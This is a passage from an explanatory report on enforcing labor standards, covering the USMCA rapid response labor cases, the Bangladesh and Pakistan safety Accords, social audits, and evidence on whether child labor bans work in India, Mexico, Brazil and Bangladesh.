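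The American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of the 32 cases concluded by mid-2025 led employers to reinstate workers they had fired over union activity. In seven cases the union that complained gained access to the workplace, and in five the company promised to recognize and bargain with it. The group supports the mechanism and wants it strengthened. Brookings counts 11 of the 32 cases in which workers got a new union, a new or revised contract, or both.

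Results have weakened since 2023, and most later cases have produced neither a new union nor a new contract. Many remedies consist of a company neutrality statement and staff training, and the American Economic Liberties Project cites a call center where such remedies did not last. The early cases may also have been easier, since rerunning a rigged vote is a clearer remedy than promising to stop intimidating people.

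US officials said in July 2025 that the cases had benefited nearly 45,000 workers and won more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. That averages about $135 each, so most of them must have gained in other ways, such as through a fair election. Brookings reports that by September 2024 eight new contracts in the car industry covered 21,348 workers and raised their pay by an average of 8.5% while inflation was 5.5%, a real gain of just under 3%. Mexico has more than five million manufacturing workers, so the cases have directly reached fewer than 1% of them.

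The cases may also have influenced employers who never faced one. Brookings partly attributes an independent union's success at a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí to fear of a petition, but it finds no effect large enough to show up in Mexican wages generally. The VU Manufacturas factory in Piedras Negras closed after two cases instead of bargaining with an independent union, although it had been close to bankruptcy before the first.

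The mechanism is also costly. Bown and Claussen (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, stress how much money and staff both governments put into it. Congress set aside $180 million over four years for projects to support Mexico's labor reforms and another $30 million over eight years for monitoring. The Trump administration has since ended some of those projects, although it announced a new $23 million award in 2026.

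### Three rulings

Most cases never reach a panel. The first one that did concerned the San Martín mine in Zacatecas, and the panel decided it had no jurisdiction. According to *Second USMCA Rapid Response Labor Panel Hears Arguments in Mexico* (2025), a legal commentary, the panel read the agreement's definition of a covered facility fairly narrowly and left it unclear how far back a claim can reach.

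In August 2025 a second panel found that Atento, a call center company in Hidalgo, had denied its workers' rights. USTR's *USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Panel Finds Denial of Rights by Atento* (2025) calls this the first successful labor case under the dispute mechanism of any trade agreement, but that overlooks the EU's case against Korea. *Lessons from the First U.S. Win in a Trade and Labor Dispute* (2025) calls it only the first win for the United States.

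The third panel visited the Camino Rojo gold mine in December 2025 and found a "severe" denial of rights in March 2026. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labor rights group, workers who supported an independent union had received death threats, and the panel confirmed that the employer had not answered their urgent requests for help. The mine's Canadian owner, Orla Mining, said it was putting further protections in place (North American Mining's *Orla Mining*, 2026).

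Panels have been slow. In October 2026, ICPA could find no final outcome in three cases in which the United States had requested panels in December 2024. Even without a panel, a case can take far longer than the 75 days allowed for the first review stages. Two workers at a tire maker in Jalisco petitioned in October 2025, Mexico found no violation in January 2026, and the governments did not agree on a remedy until October 2026. *Steelworkers join Canadian and Mexican unions in calling for improved labour rights* (St. Pierre, 2026) reports a joint statement in which Canadian, Mexican and American unions complained about delays and poor investigations. A worker without a wage may have to take another job or settle before the remedy arrives.

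### The 2026 review

At the USMCA's review on July 1, 2026, the United States refused to extend the agreement for another 16 years in its current form. The agreement, including the rapid response mechanism, remains in force until 2036, with a review every year unless all three countries agree to an extension. Labor was not among the main US reasons for refusing. It was added to the formal agenda of the US-Mexico talks in July, but the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told the Senate that labor questions would probably need more work in 2027. The talks were still open on November 27, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026).

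Unions want the mechanism to cover every export sector and more rights, including protection from child and forced labor. Mexican employers object that it is one-sided. The United States can bring a claim over any covered workplace in Mexico, but Mexico can bring one only over an American workplace already under an enforced order from the US labor board, and it has never done so. Opportimes' *Industrial policy in the USMCA includes the MLRR* reports that Mexico's car manufacturers asked for the right to file claims in the United States and Canada too.

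They have reason to suspect commercial motives. When the United States took up a case at a Yokohama tire plant in Coahuila in September 2026, it mentioned in its announcement that the company had recently closed a plant in Virginia and laid off nearly 600 people. The complaint came from a Mexican union and a group of labor lawyers, and a commercial motive for taking it up would not make it false. In Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026), another Mexican union leader says his government considers the mechanism invasive but that it has worked for his members.

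### Before the signature or after it

The importing country has the most leverage before it signs a trade agreement, because the other government still has something to gain. *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (Kim 2012) found that countries tended to improve their labor rights before concluding trade agreements with the United States. *Does Dialogue Work?* (Postnikov and Bastiaens 2014) found that EU agreements with labor provisions improved labor rights after taking effect, and attributed this to dialogue and the involvement of unions and other groups.

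As with ILO ratification, the governments that signed may have been planning the reforms anyway. This is hard to rule out for Mexico, which changed its constitution in 2017 and its labor law in 2019, before the USMCA took effect. Unions had complained to the ILO in 2009, and the United States had pressed for reform during earlier trade talks. But Brookings also describes growing domestic pressure, and the government elected in 2018 had its own reasons to weaken unions tied to the old ruling party.

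Sanctions are hard to compare with dialogue because governments have rarely used them. The Guatemalan case failed, and the Korean one had no sanctions behind it. The rapid response mechanism is the best evidence that a credible penalty can get workers their jobs back, but the law it enforces came from negotiation. Labor clauses do not seem to work mainly as hidden protectionism. Carrère, Olarreaga and Raess (2022), in *Labor Clauses in Trade Agreements*, found that the clauses had no effect on trade on average and that exports from low-income countries tended to benefit.

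### Friends and bystanders

The United States has attached labor conditions to its main preference program for developing countries, the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), since 1984. Unions and others could petition for a country's removal, but the president decided. In 1987 the Reagan administration withdrew benefits from Nicaragua, whose government it was trying to overthrow, while rejecting petitions against El Salvador, a military ally where death squads were killing unionists. But friendly governments did not always escape, since Paraguay and Chile also lost benefits. Still, a government that expects Washington to overlook its record has little reason to improve it. Panels that rule on complaints reduce this problem only once someone brings a case, and governments still choose which countries to accuse.

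Withdrawing trade benefits can also miss the employers responsible. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, the United States suspended the country's GSP benefits. But the program did not cover most clothing, so the suspension affected less than 1% of Bangladesh's exports to the United States, and few of those goods came from garment factories.

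When withdrawing benefits does affect the right industry, it may also hurt the workers there. In 2015, Swaziland, now Eswatini, lost its benefits under the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA), an American program for African countries, because it restricted unions and protest. Clothing factories lost orders and people lost jobs. The government then amended the restrictive laws and regained the benefits in 2018. Whether the reforms justified the job losses depends partly on whether the threat of withdrawal could have been enough, and on who supported the workers in the meantime. Some workers who lose their jobs may favor withdrawal, as unions in repressive countries sometimes do, but others have no say in it.

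The United States now has few trade preferences left to withdraw. The GSP expired at the end of 2020, and Congress had not renewed it more than five years later. AGOA lapsed in September 2025, and in February 2026 Congress revived it only until the end of that year. An exporter that may lose its benefits whatever it does has less reason to spend money on keeping them.

The EU's program is more stable. Its current rules run until the end of 2027, and negotiators agreed on a successor in December 2025. The poorest countries can export everything but arms to the EU tariff-free. The EU can withdraw this access for serious violations, as it partly did with Cambodia. Some other developing countries can get lower tariffs by ratifying and carrying out a list of conventions that includes the ILO's core ones. Like the Cambodian model, this rewards compliance, but it has no inspectors in the factories.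 The new rules would also let the EU withdraw trade benefits from countries that refuse to take back their own citizens, so a government could keep its labor promises and still lose the benefits.

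## Can companies hold one another to labor standards?

A clothing company can drop a factory much faster than a government can withdraw a country's trade benefits, and it doesn't need arbitrators to agree. Since the 1990s many large buyers have used this power to set labor standards for their suppliers. A buyer writes a supplier code covering matters such as wages, hours, child labor and fire exits, and does business only with suppliers that accept it. Buyers check compliance mostly through social audits, which are inspections of a supplier's working conditions that a buyer or certifier commissions.

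In a typical audit, one or two people spend a day or two at the factory. They walk through it, read the time and wage records, and interview some workers, often on the premises. Sometimes the buyer pays, but in many programs the factory pays and picks the auditor from an approved list. So the auditor's next job depends either on a factory that wants to pass or on a buyer that would rather not look for a new supplier.

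A buyer can also make its own code impossible to follow. Suppose a factory sews 300 shirts an hour and agrees to make 72,000 in five six-day weeks, which takes eight hours a day. The buyer then spends two weeks changing the color but keeps the delivery date. The factory has 18 working days left and needs more than thirteen hours a day, or 80 hours a week, but supplier codes commonly allow only 60. If it delivers late, it may have to pay for air freight or lose the customer. If it works the 80 hours and shows the auditor time cards for 60, it will probably keep both the order and its good rating. Low prices have a similar effect, because a factory that cannot afford overtime pay can falsify its records instead.

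*Does Compliance Pay?* found that honest compliance earns a factory only slightly more orders. In *The Promise and Limits of Private Power*, Locke (2013) used audit records from Nike and other large companies and found that audits brought some improvement, but that many factories stalled or moved in and out of compliance. Kuruvilla (2021), in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains*, reports that nearly half of about 40,000 audits by one large auditing company relied on false or unreliable records. Even an improved audit score is therefore hard to interpret, since the factory's owner may have become better at falsifying records.

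### Karachi and Dhaka

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had approved the factory under SA8000, a well-known private labor standard, after a local subcontractor inspected it. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but that does little to excuse the certification, because an inspector should have noticed the locked exits.

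Seven months later, on April 24, 2013, an eight-story building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh. The collapse killed at least 1,138 people, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). Cracks had appeared the day before, and a bank and shops on the lower floors had closed, but managers of the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back in. Auditors had visited two of those factories under a major industry code, but their audits did not cover the building's structure.

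Unions and campaigners had already drafted an alternative to audits. Clean Clothes Campaign, which took part in the talks, says Gap contributed to the text but announced in October 2012 that it would keep monitoring factories itself. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo signed, but the program needed more signatories to start. After Rana Plaza, 40 companies signed a new version, and by July 2015 it had 220 signatories, according to the program's own history in International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

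### A contract with unions

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was a five-year contract between the companies and unions, including two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Three representatives of the companies and three of the unions ran it, with a neutral chair from the ILO. They appointed a chief inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory, and they could not interfere with his inspections or reports unless he was clearly corrupt or incompetent. He had to publish each factory's report within six weeks, which was evidently hard to do at first. ISHN (2014) reported that about a year into the program, engineers had completed more than 800 inspections, but the Accord had published the reports and repair plans of only 50 factories.

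Each company had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs by a deadline. If a supplier refused, the company had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. In return, the companies promised to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable, or to help with loans or other support. They also promised to keep their orders from the main factories at the previous year's level for two years, as long as this was commercially viable. Workers were to keep their jobs and regular income for up to six months while a factory closed for repairs. The companies paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, and each paid at most $500,000 a year.

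The duty to stop buying was powerful because many buyers shared it. Suppose a factory owner earns $1 million a year, split equally among five buyers, and needs to spend $300,000 on fire doors and sprinklers. If one buyer threatens to leave, he risks $200,000 a year and may well find another customer, but he risks the whole million if all five have signed the same contract. The contract also spared a careful buyer from paying alone to inspect a factory that its rivals used too.

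But the companies could not easily police one another. The Accord published a list of all the factories but kept secret which companies bought from each one, so a retailer could not tell whether an unrepaired factory supplied its rival. That left the unions to enforce the contract. They could take a complaint to the committee, which had 21 days to decide, and then to binding arbitration. Courts in the company's home country could enforce the arbitration award.

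The two global federations used this power against two brands, whose names remained confidential, accusing them of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and of failing to help pay for the repairs. Both cases were settled, in December 2017 and January 2018. In the second, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. At most about $13,000 per factory would not pay for much structural work, but few companies had ever faced an enforceable claim over conditions in buildings they did not own.

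### The rival Alliance

Several large North American companies refused to sign a contract that unions could enforce. In July 2013 they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose members included Walmart and Target, according to Columbia Business School. Gap also joined.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Companies and unions | Companies |
| Who could enforce it | Unions and companies, through binding arbitration | The Alliance and its members |
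| Inspections | Engineers under an independent chief inspector | Engineering firms that the Alliance approved |
| Publication | Inspection reports and repair plans | Inspection reports and repair plans |
| Suppliers that refused repairs | Companies had to warn them, then stop buying | Members had to stop buying |
| Funding | Fees based on volume, up to $500,000 a year | Fees based on volume, up to $1 million a year |
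| Help with repairs | Prices that made repairs affordable, or other support | Access to loans |

The two programs used similar engineering standards and often inspected factories that supplied members of both. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018 and reported that its factories had completed 93% of the required repairs. This figure complicates the claim that the Accord succeeded because its contract was binding. One explanation is that the Alliance was competing with the Accord for public approval, in the same factories and with much of the same publicity, and might have done less on its own. No one can test this explanation. Unions and companies also renewed the Accord repeatedly, while the Alliance ended after five years.

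### How many hazards remain

In the first round, the Accord's inspectors found more than 80,000 hazards in 1,106 factories, according to a timeline by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That is over 70 per factory on average. Typical problems included unsound wiring and missing smoke detectors and fire doors.

In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), a Bangladeshi body named after the ready-made garment industry, took over the inspections. By June 30, 2026, its engineers had recorded 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories then covered and had verified that 81% were gone, according to RSC's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories said they had fixed another 7% and were waiting for an engineer to check. About 30,000 hazards, or 17 per factory, had therefore not passed a check. (The International Accord, the current form of the agreement, counts 297,126 findings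 at the end of September, evidently on a different basis, but gives the same 81%.)

The average also doesn't show how few factories have finished. In August 2025, only 649 of 1,891 covered factories, about a third, had received the letter that recognizes progress on the hazards from their first inspection, according to RSC's *Monthly Report August 2025* (2025). Replacing wiring and moving boxes off the stairs are fairly cheap, but each counts as much in the total as strengthening the columns. More than 60,000 of the hazards were found on later visits, since owners add machines, store goods in corridors and extend buildings, so the remaining fifth is not all left over from 2013.

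### Wages after Rana Plaza

Safer factories might still leave workers worse off if owners recovered the cost from wages. Bossavie, Cho and Heath examined this with six rounds of Bangladesh's labor force survey between 2003 and 2016. Because other things in the economy also changed after 2013, they compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries, chosen so that the mix matched the garment industry's wages and working conditions before the collapse. If, for example, garment wages then rose by 5% while wages in the mix rose by 15%, garment workers would have lost about 10% relative to what they might otherwise have earned.

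The first results were discouraging. *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, a working paper by Bossavie, Cho and Heath, found that employers offered more sick leave and improved some safety measures but gave fewer workers written contracts. Evidensia's research summary of the same title reports that by 2016 women's wages were 20% lower than the comparison implied, and the share of women with contracts was 19 percentage points lower. The suggested reason for the lower wages was that employers cut the pay of women who already earned more than the new minimum wage.

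The published article seems much more favorable. Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector*, a review of the 2023 version, reports an apparently dramatic improvement in wages and working conditions. Both versions support the finding that conditions became safer. The wage result is much less certain, because an estimate that changes so much between versions must depend heavily on choices about data and comparison groups. Neither version isolates the Accord's effect, because the study measures the combined effect of everything that followed Rana Plaza, including a higher minimum wage and retailers' new reluctance to let suppliers subcontract to small factories.

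### An experiment with safety committees

A field experiment provides clearer evidence, though on a narrower question. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many owners had ignored the rule or set up committees that did nothing. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 buyers in the Alliance that had agreed to enforce it. She selected 84 of their supplier factories and randomly chose 41 where the buyers would enforce the law for nearly a year. The other 43 were the comparison group.

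VoxDev's *Multinational enforcement of labour laws* reports that the factories under pressure complied with the law significantly more, and that their safety indicators improved by a small but statistically significant amount. Boudreau detected no loss of efficiency. The benefits were largest in factories that were already well managed, which suggests that a badly run factory may need more than a threat from its customers.

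Both groups of factories supplied Alliance members, which were already demanding repairs, so the experiment measured only what an active committee added. The effect on safety may look disappointing for that reason. The experiment also shows that buyers can make suppliers obey a law that the suppliers' government does not enforce, provided someone checks that they comply.

### What the contract did not cover

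The Accord dealt with fires, electrical faults and building collapses, and later with boilers. It did not set wages or limit working hours, and it did little for unions inside the factories beyond giving workers half the seats on safety committees and a right to refuse unsafe work. Its complaints system has received over 4,000 complaints about health and safety, a category that has included denied maternity leave and forced overtime. It has also received many complaints it could not take up, such as those about unpaid wages.

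Workers have had to win higher pay by other means. In November 2026 a government wage board voted to raise the monthly minimum from 12,500 taka to 17,000, or about $136, after weeks of protests in which police used tear gas. The workers had asked for 30,000. Khaleej Times' *Bangladesh garment workers win 36% wage rise after weeks of protests* (2026) also reported the factory owners' estimate that orders worth $254 million had moved to other countries during the unrest. The owners have an interest in a high figure, but their estimate reflects the fear of foreign competition, which the Accord did not address.

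It also reaches only the factories that supply its signatories. These tend to be the larger factories, and they employ 2.8 million of the more than four million garment workers. In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people behind locked exits. As far as the International Accord knew, no signatory bought from the factory and no RSC engineer had inspected it. Covered factories also send some work to unregistered subcontractors.

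### The owners' vote

Bangladeshi factory owners had no vote on the committee that ran the Accord, although the Accord could cut them off from most of their customers. In 2018 the country's High Court ordered the Accord to close its local office. The Accord appealed, and in 2019 it agreed with the owners' association, the BGMEA, to hand over its work to what became the RSC. The RSC's board has six members each from the industry, the brands and the unions, according to Just Style.

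The owners had a reasonable case, since foreign retailers and unions were deciding which Bangladeshi firms could supply the retailers. Campaigners worried that the brands would escape their legal duties once a national body, the RSC, ran the inspections. A compromise in August 2021 left inspections with the RSC but kept the brands liable under a new 26-month contract (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety*, 2021).

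The owners also had power outside the boardroom, as a later dispute over complaints showed. In 2025 the RSC said its board had approved a plan to hear complaints about wages, contracts and other rights. The Financial Express (2025) reported that a week before the plan was due to start, the BGMEA told its members not to answer RSC requests about such complaints. By February 2026 the plan was on hold. A brand could still have threatened to leave a factory that refused to answer, but the contract required it to do so only over safety, and owners who resisted together could expect few brands to do more than the contract required.

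### Pakistan, ten years late

In December 2022 the signatories agreed on a similar program for Pakistan. Pilot inspections of seven factories there had found that none had adequate fire exits, according to The News' *129 global brands and retailers have joined Pakistan Accord*. The program began in January 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. By the end of September 2026 it covered 457 factories with 524,668 workers, and engineers had completed 456 initial inspections.

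Hugo Boss, one of the original signatories, did not renew its commitment when the program was extended in January 2026, but said its own social audits would continue. The Polish group LPP, which has more than 100 Pakistani suppliers, did not renew either. FashionUnited's *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord* (2026) reported that inspectors had found lockable gates and goods blocking the exits at one of Hugo Boss's suppliers, and that campaigners protested outside the company's London store on the anniversary of Rana Plaza. TexTalks' *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027* (2026) reported that the company said in October it would return on January 1, 2027. The contract could bind Hugo Boss only until it expired, and after that the unions had to rely on embarrassing the company, as they would have with a voluntary code.

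### Why the Accord lasted

The Rana Plaza collapse led the companies to sign a contract that most of them had ignored a year earlier. But a disaster alone was not enough, since the Karachi fire killed more than 250 people and led to no comparable agreement in Pakistan for a decade. Foreign buyers had more at stake in Bangladesh, the world's second-largest clothing exporter, and famous brands' labels were found among the dead at Rana Plaza. The agreement's renewals did not each require a new disaster. By September 2026, the International Accord had a record 300 signatories, which bought about $26 billion worth of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to International Accord (2026).

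The buyers' power over a factory depended less on their number than on their share of its orders. The Bangladesh program had 248 companies in 2026, far too many for an informal understanding, but together they could take away most of an exporter's business. They had no such power over a factory that sold to local shops or to foreign buyers outside the agreement.

The Alliance's repair rate makes it harder to establish how much the enforceable contract mattered. It probably mattered most after the first few years, when press coverage had faded and the cheap repairs were done, because a brand that lost interest could still face arbitration. It also helped that the contract covered physical repairs, which are easier to verify than working hours. A fire door stays in place between inspections, and anyone can compare it with the published report, whereas a factory that works 60 hours during an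 audit can work 80 the next week. Cambodia's monitoring program, which did cover wages and hours, also depended on publishing what inspectors found.

The Bangladesh agreement was due to expire on December 31, 2026. Unions and brands had been preparing since April to negotiate a renewal, but in late November the International Accord's *Annual Fee* schedule for 2027 was still marked "Subject to BSA Renewal".

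## Where did banned labor practices go?

Some factories in the Bangladesh Accord sent work to unregistered workshops that the Accord's engineers never saw. This kind of leakage is possible because a rule has to define which workplaces and employers it covers, and an employer can comply by moving work just outside that definition.

| Where the rule stops | Where the work can go | Example |
|---|---|---|
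| At a minimum number of workers | Exempt workplaces | A firm runs two small workshops instead of one large one |
| At the employer's own payroll | Subcontractors | An audited factory passes part of an order to an unaudited one |
| At the door of a private home | Homes and the informal sector, meaning businesses that no government has registered | A tailor's workers finish coats at home after the workshop closes |
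| At the border | Other states or countries | A mill moves to a state with no age limit |

A size threshold makes growth expensive. India's Factories Act of 1948, for example, applied to workshops with powered machinery only if they had at least ten workers. Suppose compliance costs $100 per worker a year. A workshop with nine workers pays nothing, but hiring a tenth costs $1,000 a year on top of the new worker's wage, because the law then covers all ten. An owner with enough work for 18 people can save $1,800 a year by running two workshops of nine.

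Legislatures usually have reasons for such exemptions. Inspectors cannot visit every kitchen, and few voters want them to. But breaches are hardest to see in the exempt workplaces, so the work tends to move there.

It is difficult to measure how much banned labor practices moved across borders, because a company that relocates usually saves on wages and taxes as well. The threat of relocation can matter even within one country, as American states' postponement of child labor laws suggests. *History of child labor in the United States* (Schuman 2017) describes resistance to such laws as particularly strong in the South.

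### The sweated trades

British reformers in the late nineteenth century used "sweating" to mean long hours at very low pay, typically in small workshops and homes. In the clothing trade, a wholesaler might cut the cloth on his own premises and give it to a middleman, who paid women by the piece to sew it at home.

Factory law gave employers a reason to move work into small workshops and homes. In 1867 Parliament extended the factory laws to most manufacturing premises with 50 or more workers, but it put smaller workshops under a weaker law and left enforcement to local authorities, few of which enforced it. Factory inspectors took over enforcement in the workshops in 1871, but homes remained largely out of their reach. A master tailor who had to send his seamstresses home in the evening could give them unfinished coats to take with them. In 1895 Parliament tried to stop this by forbidding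 employers to give a woman extra work at home after a full day in the factory, but no one could tell from a finished coat whether the rule had been broken, just as no one could tell whether cloth had been woven at night.

It is uncertain how much of the growth in home work the factory laws caused. Sewing machines were cheap enough to keep at home, London workshops paid high rents, and many mothers could not leave their children to go out to work. Employers would have sent some of the work home even without the laws.

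The *Trade Boards Act 1909* regulated pay instead. Winston Churchill, who introduced the bill, told Parliament that in these trades "the good employer is undercut by the bad". The Act began with four trades: ready-made tailoring, paper boxes, lace finishing and chain making. In each, a board of employers, workers and independent members set minimum rates for work done at home as well as in the factory. An employer could still send work home, but he could no longer legally pay less for it there. Pay was also easier to check than hours, because the worker knew what she had been paid, while an inspector would have had to watch her house to find out how long she worked.

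Enforcement still depended on organized workers. In 1910 the chain-making board set a minimum of twopence-halfpenny an hour for women at Cradley Heath, near Birmingham, many of whom worked at small forges behind their homes. The Act allowed for a delay, which employers used to persuade women to sign away the new rate for several months. The women's union called a strike, and after about ten weeks the employers agreed to pay. The economic historian R. H. Tawney later studied chain making and tailoring and found that wages had risen with little sign of job losses.

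The ILO adopted a treaty on the same problem, the Home Work Convention, in 1996. Governments that ratify it agree to treat homeworkers as much like other employees as possible, including on pay, safety, minimum age and the right to organize. Only about a dozen countries had ratified it by the mid-2020s, although the ILO estimated that 260 million people worked from home in 2019. That figure includes self-employed people, whom the convention mostly does not cover. A government that ratifies it becomes responsible for protecting a large group of workers who are expensive to find, and its inspectors may have no right to enter their homes.

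### When a complete ban helps

Home work is a particular problem for child labor laws because parents often need the child's earnings. In *The Economics of Child Labor*, Basu and Van (1998) asked what a ban would do if parents send children to work only to survive. Swinnerton and Rogers, in a comment on the paper, set out the two assumptions the model depends on. The "luxury axiom" is that a family sends its children to work only if its other income is very low. The "substitution axiom" is that employers can use children in place of adults.

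In an invented example, 100 families each have one adult and one child who does half as much work as an adult. Each family needs $10 a day. If everyone works, employers have the equivalent of 150 adults and pay each adult $7, so each child earns $3.50 and the family has $10.50. No parent can afford to keep a child at home, because the family can't live on $7. Suppose that if all the children stop working, employers compete for only the 100 adults and the adult wage rises to $12. Then no parent needs to send a child to work.

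Both situations are stable, and the same families are better off in the second. One family cannot reach it alone, because withdrawing one child from work hardly affects wages. A complete ban can move all the families at once, and it may then need little enforcement, since parents who earn $12 have no reason to break it.

| | Adult's daily wage | Child's daily wage | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|
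| Children work | $7.00 | $3.50 | $10.50 |
| Complete ban, and wages rise enough | $12.00 | None | $12.00 |
| Complete ban, but wages barely rise | $7.50 | None | $7.50 |

The last row shows how even a perfectly enforced ban can do harm. If employers sell abroad at a price that foreign rivals set, they may close or shrink rather than pay $12, and families fall below the $10 they need. The model therefore supports a ban only where adults could earn enough without their children's help. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of Child Labor* (2003) describes Basu as skeptical of many interventions but not opposed to all of them, because a government may be able to move an economy at the right stage of development from one outcome to the other.

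A partial ban can also fail by pushing more children into work. If employers who hire children expect to pay fines or bribes, they may keep hiring them but pay them less. Suppose a family needs $2 a day from its children and its eldest son earns $2.10. If his pay falls by 8%, to about $1.93, a younger sister may have to start work to make up the difference. The economist Alessandro Cigno adds that if officials cannot observe what children do at home, a ban can cover only paid work in the market.

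### India's ban of 1986

India's *Child Labour (Prohibition and Regulation) Act* of 1986 only partially banned child labor. It barred children under 14 from listed occupations, such as construction, match making and rolling cigarettes, but largely exempted farming and let families employ their own children in a family business. *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation* (Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, 2015) cites reports that some factories contracted with adults who took work home for their children. A false age certificate cost about 100 rupees, a hundredth of the minimum fine. Between 2002 and 2008, inspectors found about 163,000 violations, but only about 8,700 cases ended in conviction.

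Bharadwaj and colleagues studied the law's effect by comparing children of the same age whose siblings were of different ages. The ban could reduce a 12-year-old boy's pay but not a 15-year-old's, so if the model's mechanism is right, a ten-year-old girl with a 12-year-old brother is more likely to have to work than one with a 15-year-old brother. They used national surveys from 1983, 1987–88 and 1993–94 to measure how the chance of working changed for children with and without a sibling aged 10 to 13.

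Child work was falling in India over these years, but it fell less among children with a sibling in that age group. The ban raised the chance that such a child worked by 0.9 percentage points for those aged 10 to 13, or about 8% of the earlier rate, and by 0.4 points for those aged six to nine, or about a quarter. Nearly all the extra work was in occupations the ban did not cover, and most of it was for the family's farm or business. Children's wages also fell by 7.8% relative to adults' wages, but the wage evidence is weaker because the surveys recorded wages for only about 4% of the young people in the main sample.

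The listed occupations employed only about one working child in ten, but Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that the ban affected many families because the Act also restricted hours and required rest breaks in jobs it did not ban. Those rules would have made children less attractive to employers more widely. The researchers had only one survey from before the ban, so they could not properly check whether the two groups were already diverging. But the effect was larger in states with more inspections, and it disappeared when they tested a false start date for the ban, between the two later surveys. These checks make the household explanation fairly convincing, though the inspection figures come from a decade later.

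It is much less clear whether families became poorer. The 2015 draft concluded that they were worse off, mainly because they owned slightly fewer assets and ate a slightly less varied diet. In the published version, Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020) describe the changes in assets and calories as too small to be economically meaningful, but still find that younger children attended school less.

### Bans with little effect, and two that may have worked

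Many bans seem to have changed very little. In a 1999 study, Moehling compared factory work among 13- and 14-year-olds in states with and without a minimum age of 14, using American census records from 1880, 1900 and 1910. If the laws had mattered, factory work should have fallen faster among 13-year-olds than among 14-year-olds in the states that passed them. She found little sign of this and concluded that the laws contributed little to the long decline in child labor. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. Between 1910 and 1930, states that also required parents to register births, which made a child's age harder to hide, had significantly less under-age work.

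Edmonds and Shrestha (2012), in *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor and schooling*, looked for a similar jump at the legal working age in 59 mostly low-income countries. If employers obeyed the law, paid work should rise when children reach that age, and work for the family should fall as they move into newly legal jobs. Paid work rose in only four countries, and work for the family did not fall in any of them. A child's age explained less than 1% of the variation in paid work, while household characteristics explained 63%.

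Edmonds and Shrestha measured the effect of an extra year of protection, which they acknowledge cannot show how many children would work if there were no laws. Even full compliance would leave most working children unprotected. The ILO's main convention on minimum age excludes family farms and small holdings that produce for local consumption and do not regularly hire workers. IZA World of Labor's *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?* argues that such rules should not be the focus of efforts against child labor, although they work best alongside compulsory schooling.

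Mexico had better results. In 2015 it raised the minimum working age from 14 to 15 and increased the penalties for employers. Kozhaya and Martínez Flores (2025), in *Child Labor Bans, Employment, and School Attendance*, compared teenagers born just early enough to escape the change with those born just too late. The ban reduced the chance of working by 1.2 percentage points, or 16%, and raised school enrollment by 2.2 points. They report that the decline was in paid work in manufacturing and services, and that it lasted several years.

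The evidence from Brazil, which raised its minimum age from 14 to 16 in 1998, is mixed. *Minimum Age Regulation and Child Labor* (Bargain and Boutin, 2021) could not rule out that the ban had no overall effect. *The Short- and Longer-Term Effects of a Child Labor Ban* (Piza, Souza and colleagues, 2024) found a 35% fall in paid work among urban boys, who did half of all paid child labor, and the boys remained less likely to work after they turned 16. Both findings can be right, but a result that appears in only one group is more likely to be a coincidence. Most of the decline was also in informal work, which is odd because inspectors rarely go there and leakage would have caused an increase.

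Mexico and Brazil were richer than India had been in the 1980s, so fewer families would have needed a child's wage to eat. That would fit the Basu and Van model, though Mexico's heavier penalties could also explain the difference. Bolivia further complicates the comparison, because child employment unexpectedly fell after it legalized and regulated young children's work, though working conditions did not improve (VoxDev, *Reducing child labour*, 2025).

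### The dismissals in Bangladesh

In 1992 and again in 1993, Senator Tom Harkin proposed banning American imports of goods made by children under 15. The bill never became law, but garment manufacturers in Bangladesh, who sold much of their output to the United States, dismissed large numbers of children before Congress had voted. This is the best-known story about leakage. Opponents of trade sanctions have told it ever since, usually adding that 50,000 children lost their jobs and that many ended up breaking stones or in prostitution.

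The dismissals certainly happened, but the figures are poor. Nobody had reliably counted the children in the factories beforehand, so the figure of 50,000 dismissals was an estimate. People often describe it as three-quarters of the children in the industry, which would mean that about 67,000 had worked there and some 17,000 remained. A 1995 survey found about 10,500. Both figures could be right if more children left in the meantime, but the survey does not show how many had lost their jobs earlier.

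The evidence about what happened next is even weaker. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in *The State of the World's Children 1997* that researchers had traced some of the dismissed children and found that some were in more dangerous workshops, lower-paid work or prostitution. These findings are reason enough to plan for such outcomes, but they don't show how many children were affected, because the researchers did not follow a representative sample or compare the children with similar ones who had never worked in a factory. Later accounts nevertheless put the number in the thousands.

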